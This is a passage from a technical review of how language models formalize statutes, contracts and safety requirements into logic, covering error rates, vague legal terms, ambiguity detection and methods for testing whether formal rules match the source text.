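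Syntax errors have also become rare among strong models. Newcomb and Ochoa found that about a quarter of 450 formulas were wrong, but they recorded only two syntax errors and six wrong choices of operator. Missing parts of the requirement (32), badly formed atoms (29) and formulas that could remain true when the system violated the requirement (23) were much more common. The models evidently have less trouble with the meaning of the symbols than with working out everything that a sentence requires.

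People make many of the same mistakes as models. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* takes part of its list of errors from a 2008 analysis of 604,000 wrong translations by students, who also confused connectives and reversed "if … then" statements. A human coder who checks a model's rules may therefore overlook errors that human coders also tend to make.

### Which errors persist

Models still have difficulty with logical structure, especially in long texts. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o identified atoms well but often combined them incorrectly, and it translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) ran two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, at two settings each to get four translations of every text. All four translations had the same meaning for 86.7% of robot instructions, which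 averaged nine words, but for only 25% of sections of the Virginia driving code, which averaged 273 words. Some of the disagreement may reflect real ambiguity in the law, but where the law has only one reasonable reading, at least one of the conflicting translations must be wrong.

Saha and colleagues then showed the models concrete sequences of events on which their formulas disagreed, and let them revise the formulas. They report that "unless" and "except" clauses were translated correctly, which seems to conflict with the inverted exceptions in Texas. Both findings can be true if the Texas inversions mostly arose in the translation back to English, which Saha's method does not include.

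Overall, 89 of the 106 formulas for Virginia passed a human check. For each formula, reviewers looked at one sequence of events that it forbids and judged whether the law forbids it too. This test can catch a rule that is too strict, but it will often miss one that is too lenient. If a formula contains only one of a law's three bans, everything it forbids is illegal, so the formula passes. The 84% pass rate therefore does little to rule out the missing bans that Newcomb and Ochoa found.

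Gaps in the vocabulary were the main weakness in Virginia, even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 had prepared a list of 352 atoms. One section describes several forms of aggressive driving, including speeding and following too closely. The models translated it as

```
G ¬ego_aggressive_driving
```

where "ego" is the vehicle that has to obey the rule. A correct version would define aggressive driving by the conduct that the section describes. If a log shows a car speeding and following too closely, that version can use these facts to look for a violation, whereas the short formula gives no answer until someone decides whether the driving was aggressive. A stronger model cannot fully solve this problem as long as it has to use a list that lacks the necessary atoms. It could help by writing a better list, or by reporting that an atom is missing.

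Models are also unreliable at encoding priorities between rules. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, GPT-4.1 captured many "unless" exceptions but did not consistently record which of two conflicting norms prevails. A translation without these priorities can represent each rule correctly and still leave unclear which one applies when, for example, an emergency rule conflicts with an ordinary one.

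There is too little evidence to tell whether newer models handle cross-references better. The models in Horner's study failed at this, but they all date from 2025 or earlier. Amrollahi and colleagues formalized each rule separately, so they could not test cross-references. Saha and colleagues added the text of any section that a law refers to, but did not measure how much this helped.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks, although over 90% of the temporal logic formulas are grammatically valid. Models can do much better on more restricted tasks. Saha and colleagues reached 96.4% and 100% on benchmarks of short instructions after removing the ambiguous cases. GPT-6 did almost as well on Han's tax forms, which state their thresholds and cross-references line by line.

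## Vague terms that the translation settles without saying so

Many norms contain words such as "reasonable", which have no single correct formula. A reviewer therefore can't compare the translation with a correct version, as they could for an inverted exception or a missing ban. The translator still has to decide how to handle the word, and the finished rule seldom shows that anyone made a choice.

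### Open texture

*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly bans cars and motorcycles. Bicycles, roller skates and baby strollers are arguably vehicles too, but excluding them seems unreasonable. It is also unclear whether the rule should keep out an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim, or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. Hart called this feature of language open texture. A term has a settled core, where people can simply apply it, and a penumbra, where someone has to decide whether it applies. Adding definitions does not remove the penumbra, because the words in the definitions have borderline cases of their own.

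*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it begins to apply. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague, since it may be unclear whether an insult causes enough distress to count as emotional harm. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of retail policies, lists missing conditions as a separate type of ambiguity, such as when a rule gives no outcome for some situations.

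Legislators often leave a term open on purpose. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), they use words like "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable" to give courts discretion over individual cases. A translator who makes a term precise may be helping if the term was vague by accident, but takes the decision away from the judge if the legislature meant a judge to decide.

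### One clause, three translations

Suppose a contract says that the supplier must pay a refund "within a reasonable time". A language model could translate this in at least three ways:

```
Atom:     refundDue(X), ¬refundedInReasonableTime(X) ⇒ breach(X)
Number:   refundDue(X), daysUnpaid(X) > 14 ⇒ breach(X)
Dropped:  refundDue(X) ⇒ O refund(X)
```

Suppose the supplier pays on day 20 because the consumer's bank mistakenly rejected the first transfer. Under the first rule, whoever fills in the atom decides the result after the event and can take the bank's mistake into account. Under the second rule, the supplier is in breach because the model wrote "14", which set the limit before anyone knew about the rejected transfer.

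The third rule contains no deadline, so paying on day 20 or day 200 complies with it, and the supplier in effect sets the deadline. But if a program checks for unmet obligations every night, it reports a breach on the first night, so whoever scheduled the program sets the deadline instead. All three rules parse, and a solver would not reject any of them.

### Programmers who did not notice they were interpreting

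People settle vague terms in the same three ways. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked 15 small teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an advice tool. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Under the statute, a debtor still owes student loans after bankruptcy unless repaying them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

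Courts disagree about what "undue hardship" means. Most federal circuits use the Brunner test, under which debtors must show that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Two circuits use a more lenient test based on all the circumstances. A faithful translation would therefore depend on where the debtor lives.

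None of the nine computer science teams recognized "undue hardship" as ambiguous. One team dropped the phrase, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to discharge. Six copied it into a question and left the debtor to work out what it meant. Two used a definition from disability law, which concerns hardship to employers. Three found the Brunner test online but did not use it.

All six law students noticed the problem. One of their teams had its tool tell users to consult a lawyer. The other five encoded a stricter version of the law because they thought a computer needed sharp boundaries. Several of them replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have discharged the loans of people above that line and allow debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet.

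Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the law students, said they would let their tool determine the outcome of court cases. The participants were students and recent graduates with a few hours for the task, so professional teams may do better. The study also took place in 2021, without language models, but a programmer reviewing a model's translation today could overlook "undue hardship" just as easily.

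Dividing the work between lawyers and programmers can make such choices harder to see. *Catala* describes how lawyers write a detailed specification of a statute and programmers code from it, often without going back to the statute. A programmer who reads only the specification cannot tell whether the legislature or a colleague chose a number such as "14 days".

Even a numerical rule requires interpretation. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote code to enforce speed limits, using speeds recorded on an hour-long commute. They had to decide, for example, whether a driver who exceeds the limit twice on one trip has committed one offence or two. Woodrow Hartzog, one of the researchers, says in Stanford CIS's *If you hate red-light cameras, you’ll really hate speeding ticket robots* that converting a simple law into code was "significantly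 more complicated than one thought".

### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model gives only one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle its meaning. They list nine risks of this at three levels.

| Level | Risks |
| --- | --- |
| Process | People stop deliberating, lose the skill of interpretation, and cede authority over meaning to the companies that build and deploy models |
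| Output | Users no longer see the other readings or the borderline status of a case, and a value judgment looks like a neutral fact |
| Ecosystem | An early reading becomes the default, models converge on one reading, groups lose a shared meaning, and people become less tolerant of ambiguity |

Their legal examples come from American judges. In *Snell*, an insurance dispute depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered yes without qualification, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. Newsom also tested the phrase "physically restrained". In an animal cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl asked the more factual question of whether it harms a dog to spend more than an hour in a car when the temperature outside is 98°F.

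Critics of this practice mostly argue that the models are unreliable, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that even a perfectly reliable model would be a problem. "Landscaping" can mean changing how land looks, maintaining its plants or altering the environment more broadly, and a judge is supposed to choose between such readings and give reasons that others can challenge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the same argument to a study by He and colleagues, in which models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity, and argue that the result might have been worse if the models had all agreed, because nobody would have seen that there was a choice.

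The paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often these harms occur. Its concern about lost reasons seems stronger for formal rules than for judges who consult a chatbot. Judge Newsom still had to justify a decision in a single case, whereas the "14" in the refund rule comes with no justification and applies to every refund until somebody changes it.

### Formalizing a requirement five times

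If a model settles a term silently, running it several times may reveal that there was something to settle. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, built a system called VERIMED on this idea. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a fixed list of 85 variables and had it translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, at a setting that makes its output vary. An SMT solver then compared the translations in pairs. Translations A and B are equivalent if both of these formulas are unsatisfiable:

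```
C ∧ A ∧ ¬B
C ∧ B ∧ ¬A
```

C stands for background facts, for example that flow rates are never negative. If either formula is satisfiable, the solver returns a state of the machine that one translation allows and the other forbids.

The method flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (19%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 30%). Two of the flagged requirements set the limit for air in the bloodline at 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and at 0.3 mL for flows of "200 to 400 mL/min". Both ranges include 200 mL/min, and the translations disagreed about that flow. VERIMED showed the model cases where the translations disagreed, and the model rewrote the requirements until all five translations agreed. The method then flagged none of the 64, and the system passed the new wording to the user for review.

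The concrete states are the most useful part, because an engineer can answer a question about a flow of 200 without reading any logic. The rewriting is riskier. In one requirement, a pump delivers anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The model changed this to "at exactly the set rate", and the translations now agree because it deleted the volume option.

Agreement among the five translations doesn't prove that a requirement is clear, because they all come from the same model, which may repeat the same assumption each time. The fixed list of variables can also hide vagueness. One requirement applies if the concentration of the dialysis fluid is "incorrect", and its rewritten version still doesn't define "incorrect". If the list has a single true-or-false variable for this, all five translations will use it and match. The refund clause would pass too, with five copies of `refundedInReasonableTime`.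 VERIMED is therefore better at finding ambiguity than vagueness.

Disagreement doesn't prove ambiguity either. In one flagged requirement, the rewriting changed little more than "put the machine in bypass" to "activate bypass mode", and the original seems to have only one reading. Hall and Eiers did not compare the flags with human judgments of which requirements are ambiguous, so the rates of false alarms and missed cases are unknown.

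*Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) applies a similar method to a city's health policy. It found, among other things, that the text did not clearly define what counts as accepting health guidance, and it repaired the text. Such a repair amounts to a proposed amendment, which the city would have to adopt.

### Four remedies and their costs

**Leaving the term to a person.** The simplest remedy is to keep the vague term as an atom and have a person decide whether it is true. Sergot's group did this with "good character" in 1986. This preserves the judgment that the text calls for, but a qualified person has to make it in every case. Six of Escher's teams left that judgment to the debtor. According to a study that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite, the US tax authority's online assistant similarly asks taxpayers whether an expense is "necessary",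 and they may learn only later that courts disagree with their answer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes keeping the original provision, with its ordinary legal interpretation, alongside any coded rules, which at least gives the person the actual words to interpret.

**Letting a model judge.** A language model can also decide whether a vague term applies when a case comes up. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) converts a policy into a program in which small models answer narrow questions and ordinary code combines the answers. One of its four test policies tells a customer service agent to escalate when a user has raised the same unresolved issue at least three times. A model can judge whether two messages raise the same issue, and code can count how many times the user has raised it.

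With the small model GPT-5.4-nano, these programs scored between 0.78 and 0.87 out of 1 on the four tasks, compared with 0.38 to 0.60 when the same model applied each policy in a single step. Their answers were also more consistent. When Mazza and Levi ran one task five times, two open-weight models using a SCOPE program changed their answer on 5–7% of the samples, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro applying the policy directly. The open-weight models ran with reasoning turned off and the other two with it on, so the program may not explain the whole difference.

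A consistent answer to a borderline question can still be wrong, and the training method probably helps little with such questions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the programs and invented difficult cases to improve them. A case was kept only if its intended label matched a second label, which the same model assigned after reading the full policy. This removes mislabelled cases, but it also removes cases that the model reads in two ways, which are likely to include many borderline ones. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on this model's reading of the policy.

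Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a safer design, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy. This requires several model calls per case and some of the policymakers' time.

Replacing "a reasonable time" with a fixed threshold of 14 days makes the rule easy to compute and lets both parties know in advance what it requires. But it gives the wrong result in some cases near the threshold, as with the rejected bank transfer. A threshold may also shift the law in one direction, as the poverty line did. The rule should therefore include a record of the original words, the chosen number, the reason for it and the name of someone with authority to approve it. Without that record, the next programmer will probably assume the 14 days came from the contract.

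Asking the author what a vague term means works well for a company's own policy or a user's instructions to an agent, but a legislature will not answer questions about a statute. Authors also have limited patience, so the system has to find the few questions worth asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them, so they may not realize that their request has several reasonable readings.

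To find vague terms precisely, *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) looks for a strong formula that certainly implies the sentence and a weak formula that the sentence certainly implies. In its example, the strong formula requires a policy to hold always, and the weak one requires it to hold only for requests that actually arrive. The text leaves open the situations that satisfy the weak formula but not the strong one, and its author can be asked about exactly these.

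People may find concrete cases easier to judge than formulas. Caputo suggests having a language model generate applications of a principle, so that people can mark the ones that fit their understanding of it. For the refund clause, one case could be the payment on day 20. Caputo concedes that models may mostly produce cases near the core of a term, where the answers are least informative. A solver could help by supplying cases on which two translations disagree.

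### Whether to formalize open-textured law at all

Another option is not to translate such provisions. Escher and colleagues trace this view to the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argues that software suits areas of law where outcomes are predictable, such as personal income tax. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* similarly places tax, financial regulation, data protection and the operation of machines among the areas that people can formalize, and constitutional interpretation outside them. But a single law often mixes precise and vague provisions. The European Union's data protection regulation, for instance, combines a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches with a duty to take "appropriate" security measures.

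People can apparently find the open-textured parts quite reliably. In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), annotators marked the open-textured words in legal texts, and their agreement averaged 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four annotators flagged much the same clauses as a group of 24. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models for this task.

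Provisions sorted as clear can still be hard to translate. Courts agree on one part of the bankruptcy statute, under which a tool has to assess debts from fraud, child support and student loans separately. Only two of the 15 tools did this correctly. Some stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported child support, and others implied that people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school. Escher and colleagues found that teams with a law student did not have a lower error rate.

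*Closing the Loop* argues that formalization can extend to open-textured law. Its proposed system would prove that the result of a calculation, such as a deadline, follows from the formal rules. For open-textured questions, it would prove only that the argument covers every required step in the right order, and a model or a person would make the judgments.

The argument relies on the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent, in which each decision leaves fewer open cases. Suppose a court rules that a moped is a vehicle under the park rule because its dangerous speed outweighs its recreational use. A later court must then treat a fast motorized scooter the same way. A child's tricycle stays outside the rule because it poses no such danger. An ambulance raises a new consideration, so the next court is free to decide that case either way.

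Precedent does not always settle what a vague term means. The paper's footnotes mention a dispute over whether a dredge is a "vessel". An appeals court treated an earlier decision about a similar platform as deciding the question, but the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court, so a rule based on the earlier decision would have been wrong. Courts have also ruled on "undue hardship" many times, and the circuits still use two different tests.

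The paper's main example of a structural check is the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which courts apply to some laws with a five-factor test. The system would require an answer and a written justification for each factor. It would also enforce the rule that if the regulated activity is not economic, the other factors cannot make the law constitutional. That rule is an interpretation, because in *United States v. Morrison* (2000) the Supreme Court said it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of noneconomic activity.

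*Closing the Loop* acknowledges that its system cannot guarantee that the judgments or the formal rules are correct, and it reports no tests against other systems. Its approach is most promising where courts have already produced a list of factors. The refund clause has no such list, so a structural check could do little more than require someone to record whether the delay was reasonable and why, though that would still be better than an unexplained "14".

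## Testing whether the formal rule means what the text means

A solver can decide whether two formulas mean the same thing by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. It cannot compare a formula with a sentence such as the complaint clause in this way, because someone would first have to write down in logic when the sentence is true, and that is the translation being tested.

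Every test therefore uses a substitute for the sentence. The substitute may be an expert's formula, another formula from a language model, or a person's verdict on a concrete case, and any of these can be wrong.

### Comparison with an expert's version

A gold standard is a fair measure only if other experts would have written much the same rules. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) tested this in the copyright experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Encoding legislation*. In the first week, the three coders separately translated the Copyright Act's fair dealing exceptions. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on the main atoms, then separately translated the sections on what copyright covers and how people infringe it. A program calculated the number of atoms and rules each pair of coders shared, as a percentage of the average number the two had written. The table gives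 the averages for the three pairs.

| | Atoms as written | Atoms after cleaning | Rules as written | Rules after cleaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1, no agreed atoms | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Week 2, agreed atoms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |

For the cleaned versions, the researchers standardized the form and tense of names, removed words like "the", and repaired some rules that would not run. Even then, no pair agreed on more than 29% of its rules in the first week, and agreement ranged from 27% to 53% in the second.

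The figures given earlier, from Horner and colleagues, differ somewhat from Witt's. Horner and colleagues report 3% agreement in meaning on the first week's rules, but in Witt's tables 3% appears only as one pair's score in the second week, before cleaning.

The coders translated different sections in the second week, so the meeting may not explain the whole improvement. They also disagreed about the law less than the low scores suggest. One section gives copyright owners an exclusive right to rent out certain works "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule with the condition that the work is not a computer program. Another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a ranking of the two. Neither version gives a rental right over a computer program, but they count as different when agreement is measured by shared rules. Where the Act mentions "research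 or study", one coder used a single atom and another used eight.

Training can increase agreement between coders, at least under supervision. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), two groups of four law students in Dhaka learned a detailed method for choosing atoms and writing rules. While researchers monitored their work, the groups' rules agreed 87% of the time as written and about 97% in meaning. When the groups worked on other sections alone, agreement fell to 18% as written and 37.5% in meaning. The researchers helped both groups during the monitored work, so the higher figures may partly reflect the researchers' own interpretation.

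Novotná and Libal, in *An Evaluation of Methodologies for Legal Formalization*, doubt that comparing formalizations with a gold standard is a suitable test, because even legal experts struggle to find a single correct formalization. They recommend having independent lawyers judge each formalization instead, and expect them to broadly agree on most rules because most legal questions are easy. They knew of only two recent projects that had tried this, one with four lawyers and one with 18 law students. Most lawyers cannot read the formulas, so someone has to translate them back into words, and errors in that translation can hide mistakes in the formal rules.

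One-to-one matching of rules creates another problem because it counts every unmatched rule as an error. For clause 8.2.1(a)(i) of the Australian Code, the expert wrote three rules, while the models in Horner's study typically wrote six that were more detailed. If three of the six match the expert's, the model's precision is 50%, even if all six are correct.

A model can also lose marks for noticing something that the expert missed. Clause 8.2.1(b) requires a supplier to explain its internal prioritization and escalation processes in two situations: when a consumer is dissatisfied with the timeframes for handling a complaint, and when a consumer wants the complaint treated as urgent. The gold standard covers only the first. Some models added rules for the second, such as

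```
complaint(X), consumerRequestsUrgent(X)
  ⇒ O informInternalPrioritisation(X)
```

If a consumer asks for urgent treatment and the supplier explains nothing, the model's rule correctly reports a breach, but the expert's rule does not. The scoring still counts the model's rule as an error, so a model that repeated the expert's omission would have scored higher.

Published benchmarks can be unreliable too. Before testing their NeuroSTAR system, Saha and colleagues checked four datasets that pair English requirements with reference temporal logic formulas and removed 48% of the pairs. Of those removed, 76 were test items that also appeared in the training data, 60 were ambiguous, and the remaining 18 had formulas that were wrong, trivially true or false, or different in meaning when runs are finite.

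One ambiguous instruction to a robot is "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there". A robot that passes through AP2 on its way to AP1 satisfies the reference formula, although the word "first" arguably rules this out. The dataset's formulas consistently follow the looser reading, so any system trained on them has an advantage. On a similar dataset of synthetic requirements, a trained system called AdaRule scored 78.9% and NeuroSTAR scored 75.8% with the ambiguous items included. Without them, NeuroSTAR scored 100% and AdaRule scored 81.6%.

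A solver can remove the problem with leftover rules by comparing complete rule sets. Six rules then count as equal to three if the two sets never give different results. Saha and colleagues score single formulas this way. The comparison requires both versions to use the same atoms. The solver would still report a difference for the urgent complaint, but it would return that case as an example, and a person could see that the model was right.

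A gold standard also exists only for text that an expert has already formalized. It can help someone choose a model and a prompt, but it cannot test the translation of a new statute.

### Translating there and back

The roundtrip check that Amrollahi and colleagues used on the Texas rules needs no expert translation. The model translates the rule into formula A, describes A in English, and then translates that description into formula B. Each step is a new conversation, so the model does not see the original rule after the first step. A solver then looks for a situation that makes ¬(A = B) true. The desired result is "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), which means the formulas are equivalent.

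If the formulas differ, a model reads the original rule, both formulas and the English description, and identifies the first step that went wrong. The model then redoes that step using a repair prompt and repeats the later steps. The system allows up to three rounds of repair. The table shows the percentage of Texas rules with equivalent formulas before and after repair. "Full rerun" means starting again from the original rule without a diagnosis.

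| Rules | Model | Before repair | Full rerun | Targeted repair | Targeted repair, Claude diagnosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 traffic rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 65 | 85 | same |
| 150 traffic rules | GPT-5.2 | 61 | 85 | 83 | 91 |
| 77 wildlife rules | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 82 | 86 | same |
| 76 wildlife rules | GPT-5.2 | 67 | 86 | 79 | 95 |

In two repeats of the whole experiment, targeted repair's small advantage over full reruns disappeared for Claude on the wildlife rules. The other results were stable.

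Only a repair of step 1 changes formula A, the formula people would go on to use, so an increase from 45% to 85% does not mean that 40% of the translations improved. Claude blamed step 1 in 25% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 32% on wildlife rules, so most repairs changed only the English description or formula B. If those diagnoses were right, formula A was already fine and the failed check was a false alarm. Otherwise, the repair made the two formulas agree without fixing the error in formula A.

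Some of the diagnoses may be wrong. A researcher who examined 11 failed rules agreed with Claude about the faulty step in seven of them. GPT-5.2 placed the fault in step 1 in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, mostly because the prompt was to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. With a prompt to consider all the steps together, the share of first-round diagnoses that placed the fault in step 1 fell from 84% to 9% on traffic rules and from 96% to 16% on wildlife rules.

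A more basic weakness is that the check passes any error that survives all the steps. Suppose the model overlooks clause (e) when it translates the complaint clause:

```
Clause:     close only with consent or after complying
            with (c), (d) or (e)
Formula A:  close → (consent ∨ doneC ∨ doneD)
English:    "A supplier may close a complaint only with consent
            or after complying with (c) or (d)."
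Formula B:  close → (consent ∨ doneC ∨ doneD)
```

The solver returns "UNSAT", so the translation passes. A supplier that has complied with (e) and closes the complaint now violates both formulas, although the clause allows it. Step 3 could not restore the missing ground, because the model no longer had the clause. But anyone who reads the English description next to the clause can spot the omission in a few seconds, so the description may be the roundtrip's most useful output.

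To estimate how often equivalent formulas had lost the original meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model compare each rule with its English description. Across all the repair experiments, it labelled the two as unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. General-purpose classifiers like this one are known to rely too much on shared words, so the 16% is a rough figure.

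The researcher who judged 8 of 11 failed formalizations faithful also read 14 that had passed. Thirteen were faithful and one had a minor detail wrong, which suggests that the true error rate is lower than 16%. But the difference between the failed and passed groups could easily be chance, so a failed roundtrip is a reason to check a rule and only weak evidence that the rule is wrong.

### Comparing independent translations

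In a roundtrip, an omission in the first step carries over to every later step. Independent translations all start from the original text, so one may include what another left out. VERIMED compares five translations by the same model, and Amazon's compliance checker also uses redundant translation.

NeuroSTAR converts each of its four translations into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and accepts or rejects it. For each translation, it then builds two more automata. One accepts the runs that only this translation allows, and the other accepts the runs that it forbids but at least one other allows. If neither accepts any run for any of the four translations, the translations are all equivalent.

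Otherwise, the system picks a few short runs from these automata, and Kimi K2.5 judges whether the original text allows each one. Saha and colleagues reason that judging a run is easier for a language model than writing a correct formula. Each translator receives the verdicts on its own formula, along with the other translators' formulas, and tries again. The process ends when all the formulas are equivalent, or when at least three need few corrections and the most typical of these closely resembles another.

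NeuroSTAR improves modestly on ordinary prompting. With the same models and number of examples, it gained 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points on five of the six dataset versions and lost 0.7 on the other. These requirements are mostly short, and a single translation was usually right already. Legal texts leave more room for improvement. The first translations of the Virginia driving laws mostly disagreed with each other, but the process eventually settled on a formula for 107 of the 108.

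That final agreement is weaker evidence than agreement in the first round, because after the first round every translator has read the others' formulas. The translations are then no longer independent, and a confident mistake can spread. Even in the first round, all the translators may make the same mistake, and NeuroSTAR accepts their formula without further checks. Saha and colleagues allowed this because in their tests the models were much more likely to be right together than wrong together. Those tests may be a poor guide to long statutes, where the translators also share one list of atoms and any gaps in it.

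If the translators choose their own atoms, they don't share those gaps, but their formulas are harder to compare. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models formalize ten provisions of European Union law, including parts of the data protection regulation and the AI Act. Each model wrote a tree of conditions that leads to one yes-or-no result, such as whether a contract term is unfair. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the concepts in different trees, and a solver compared the trees in pairs. Of the 304 pairs with enough concepts in common, about half gave different results in at least one case.

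The extent to which two trees could be matched had almost no relation to the number of cases on which they differed. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that two formalizations with the same concepts lead to the same decisions. The matching may also be wrong. Vernie and Grabmair found that Claude, the most consistent of the three models they tried for this step, missed some concepts that it should have matched.

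Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the other models in 71% of its pairs, and Qwen 3.5 in 32%. These rates do not show which model translates better, because a model that disagrees with all the others may be the only one that is right. Somebody who knows the law has to resolve the disagreements that a solver finds.

### Concrete cases

Most lawyers cannot tell which of two formulas is correct, but they can tell whether a supplier broke the rules on a particular day. A solver can find cases where the two formulas give different results, and a lawyer can then say which result is right.

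Suppose two models translate the complaint clause and choose different readings of "complied with" in the earlier example, where clause (c) requires a letter and a ten-day wait. Clauses (d) and (e) are left out to keep the formulas short:

```
Version 1:  close → (consent ∨ ¬unreachable
                     ∨ (letterSent ∧ waitedTenDays))
Version 2:  close → (consent ∨ (unreachable
                     ∧ letterSent ∧ waitedTenDays))
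```

Version 1 counts not violating (c) as compliance, while version 2 requires the supplier to have performed the duty. The five atoms allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of facts, and the versions give different results for four of them. In all four, the supplier closes the complaint, the consumer has not consented, and the supplier was able to reach the consumer. The letter and the ten days make no difference. One question therefore covers the whole disagreement:

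> A consumer complains about a bill. The supplier phones her the same afternoon and offers a partial refund, which she rejects. The supplier then closes the complaint without doing anything else. Has the supplier broken the rule?

A lawyer would almost certainly say yes. Version 1 allows this closure, so it is wrong, and the lawyer can discover this without reading a formula.

Vernie and Grabmair apply the same idea to much larger formulas. Their solver looks for the smallest sets of facts that force two formalizations to differ, whatever the other facts are. One pair had 58,283 of these sets, too many to read. The program groups cases that have the same cause, keeps only the case with the fewest facts in each group, and limits each provision to 25 cases. This left 148 cases across the ten provisions, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned these cases into short stories.

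One story concerns a company that sells police forces a system for inferring people's race from their faces. Four models' formalizations of the AI Act prohibit the system and four do not. The Act's exception mentions the labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and then the categorizing of biometric data in law enforcement. The formalizations that do not prohibit the system treat law enforcement as an exception in its own right, while the other four also require lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators disagree about this exception too, so no translator should settle its meaning alone.

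In another story, a gym manager improvises a clause during a sign-up meeting that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The new member has no chance to change it, and the gym cannot prove that the two sides negotiated it. European law protects consumers against unfair terms that were not individually negotiated. Kimi K2.5's formalization is clearly wrong here. It applies this protection only if the gym both drafted the term in advance and fails to prove negotiation, so it does not treat the clause as unfair. Claude's and GLM-5.1's versions require only one of these conditions, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

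Comparing two formalizations cannot reveal an error that they share. In the same example, GLM-5.1 and Kimi both treat the rule about terms drafted in advance as a complete definition of "not individually negotiated", although the directive presents it as only one way for a term to qualify. The method also relies on a model to write the stories, and Vernie and Grabmair did not test whether each story matches the facts that the solver found. If a story leaves out one of those facts, the lawyer judges a different case from the one the solver found.

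Cases with known verdicts can catch shared errors. They may come from court decisions, a regulator's examples or past files, like the accountants' tax returns that Han and colleagues used. For the complaint clause, a useful set has four lawful closures, each with only one of the four grounds, and one unlawful closure with no ground. The closure based only on clause (e) exposes the omission that the roundtrip check missed, and the unlawful closure would catch a missing ban.

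A set of test cases needs unlawful examples to show whether the formal rule is too lenient, and lawful examples to show whether it is too strict.

Test cases can never cover everything, since a rule with 20 atoms has over a million combinations of facts. A formula can also give the right verdict on a case for the wrong reason. The cases should come from someone who has not read the formal rules, so that they do not repeat any misreading of the text in those rules.

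### An order for testing

The tests find different errors and need different amounts of a lawyer's time, so it makes sense to run the cheap ones first and use the results to decide what the lawyer should read. A reasonable order is:

1. An expert formalizes a small sample of the text. The team uses it to choose a model and a prompt, and reads any extra rules that the model writes before counting them as errors.
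2. At least two models from different companies translate each clause separately, with the same defined atoms and the option to report that an atom is missing. A solver compares the results.
3. Where the translations differ, a lawyer decides the shortest case that separates them, without knowing which model gave which answer. If the lawyer cannot decide, the text itself may be ambiguous, and the question goes to its author or stays open for a person to judge in each case.
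4. Where the translations agree, a model describes the rule in English, and a person reads the description next to the original, looking mainly for omissions. With thousands of rules, a full roundtrip can help to decide which ones to read first.
5. Someone who has not seen the formal rules writes lawful and unlawful cases, including one for every exception. The team runs these on the merged rule set, because conflicts between clauses do not appear when each clause runs alone.
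6. The team keeps every case and verdict, and runs them all again whenever the text, the vocabulary or the rules change.

After an amendment, some of the old verdicts will be wrong. A lawyer has to correct those first, or a faithful translation of the new text will fail the tests.

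## Translating contracts

Unlike a statute, which applies to everyone who fits its description, a contract applies to the parties who signed it, so the translator has more to record. Every duty in a contract has a debtor, who must perform it, and a creditor, who can insist on it. The parties may also hold powers, which are rights to create, change, suspend or end duties. Many duties and powers arise only after an event such as an order or a missed payment. Most contracts also set out what follows a breach, such as a late fee or a right to cancel.

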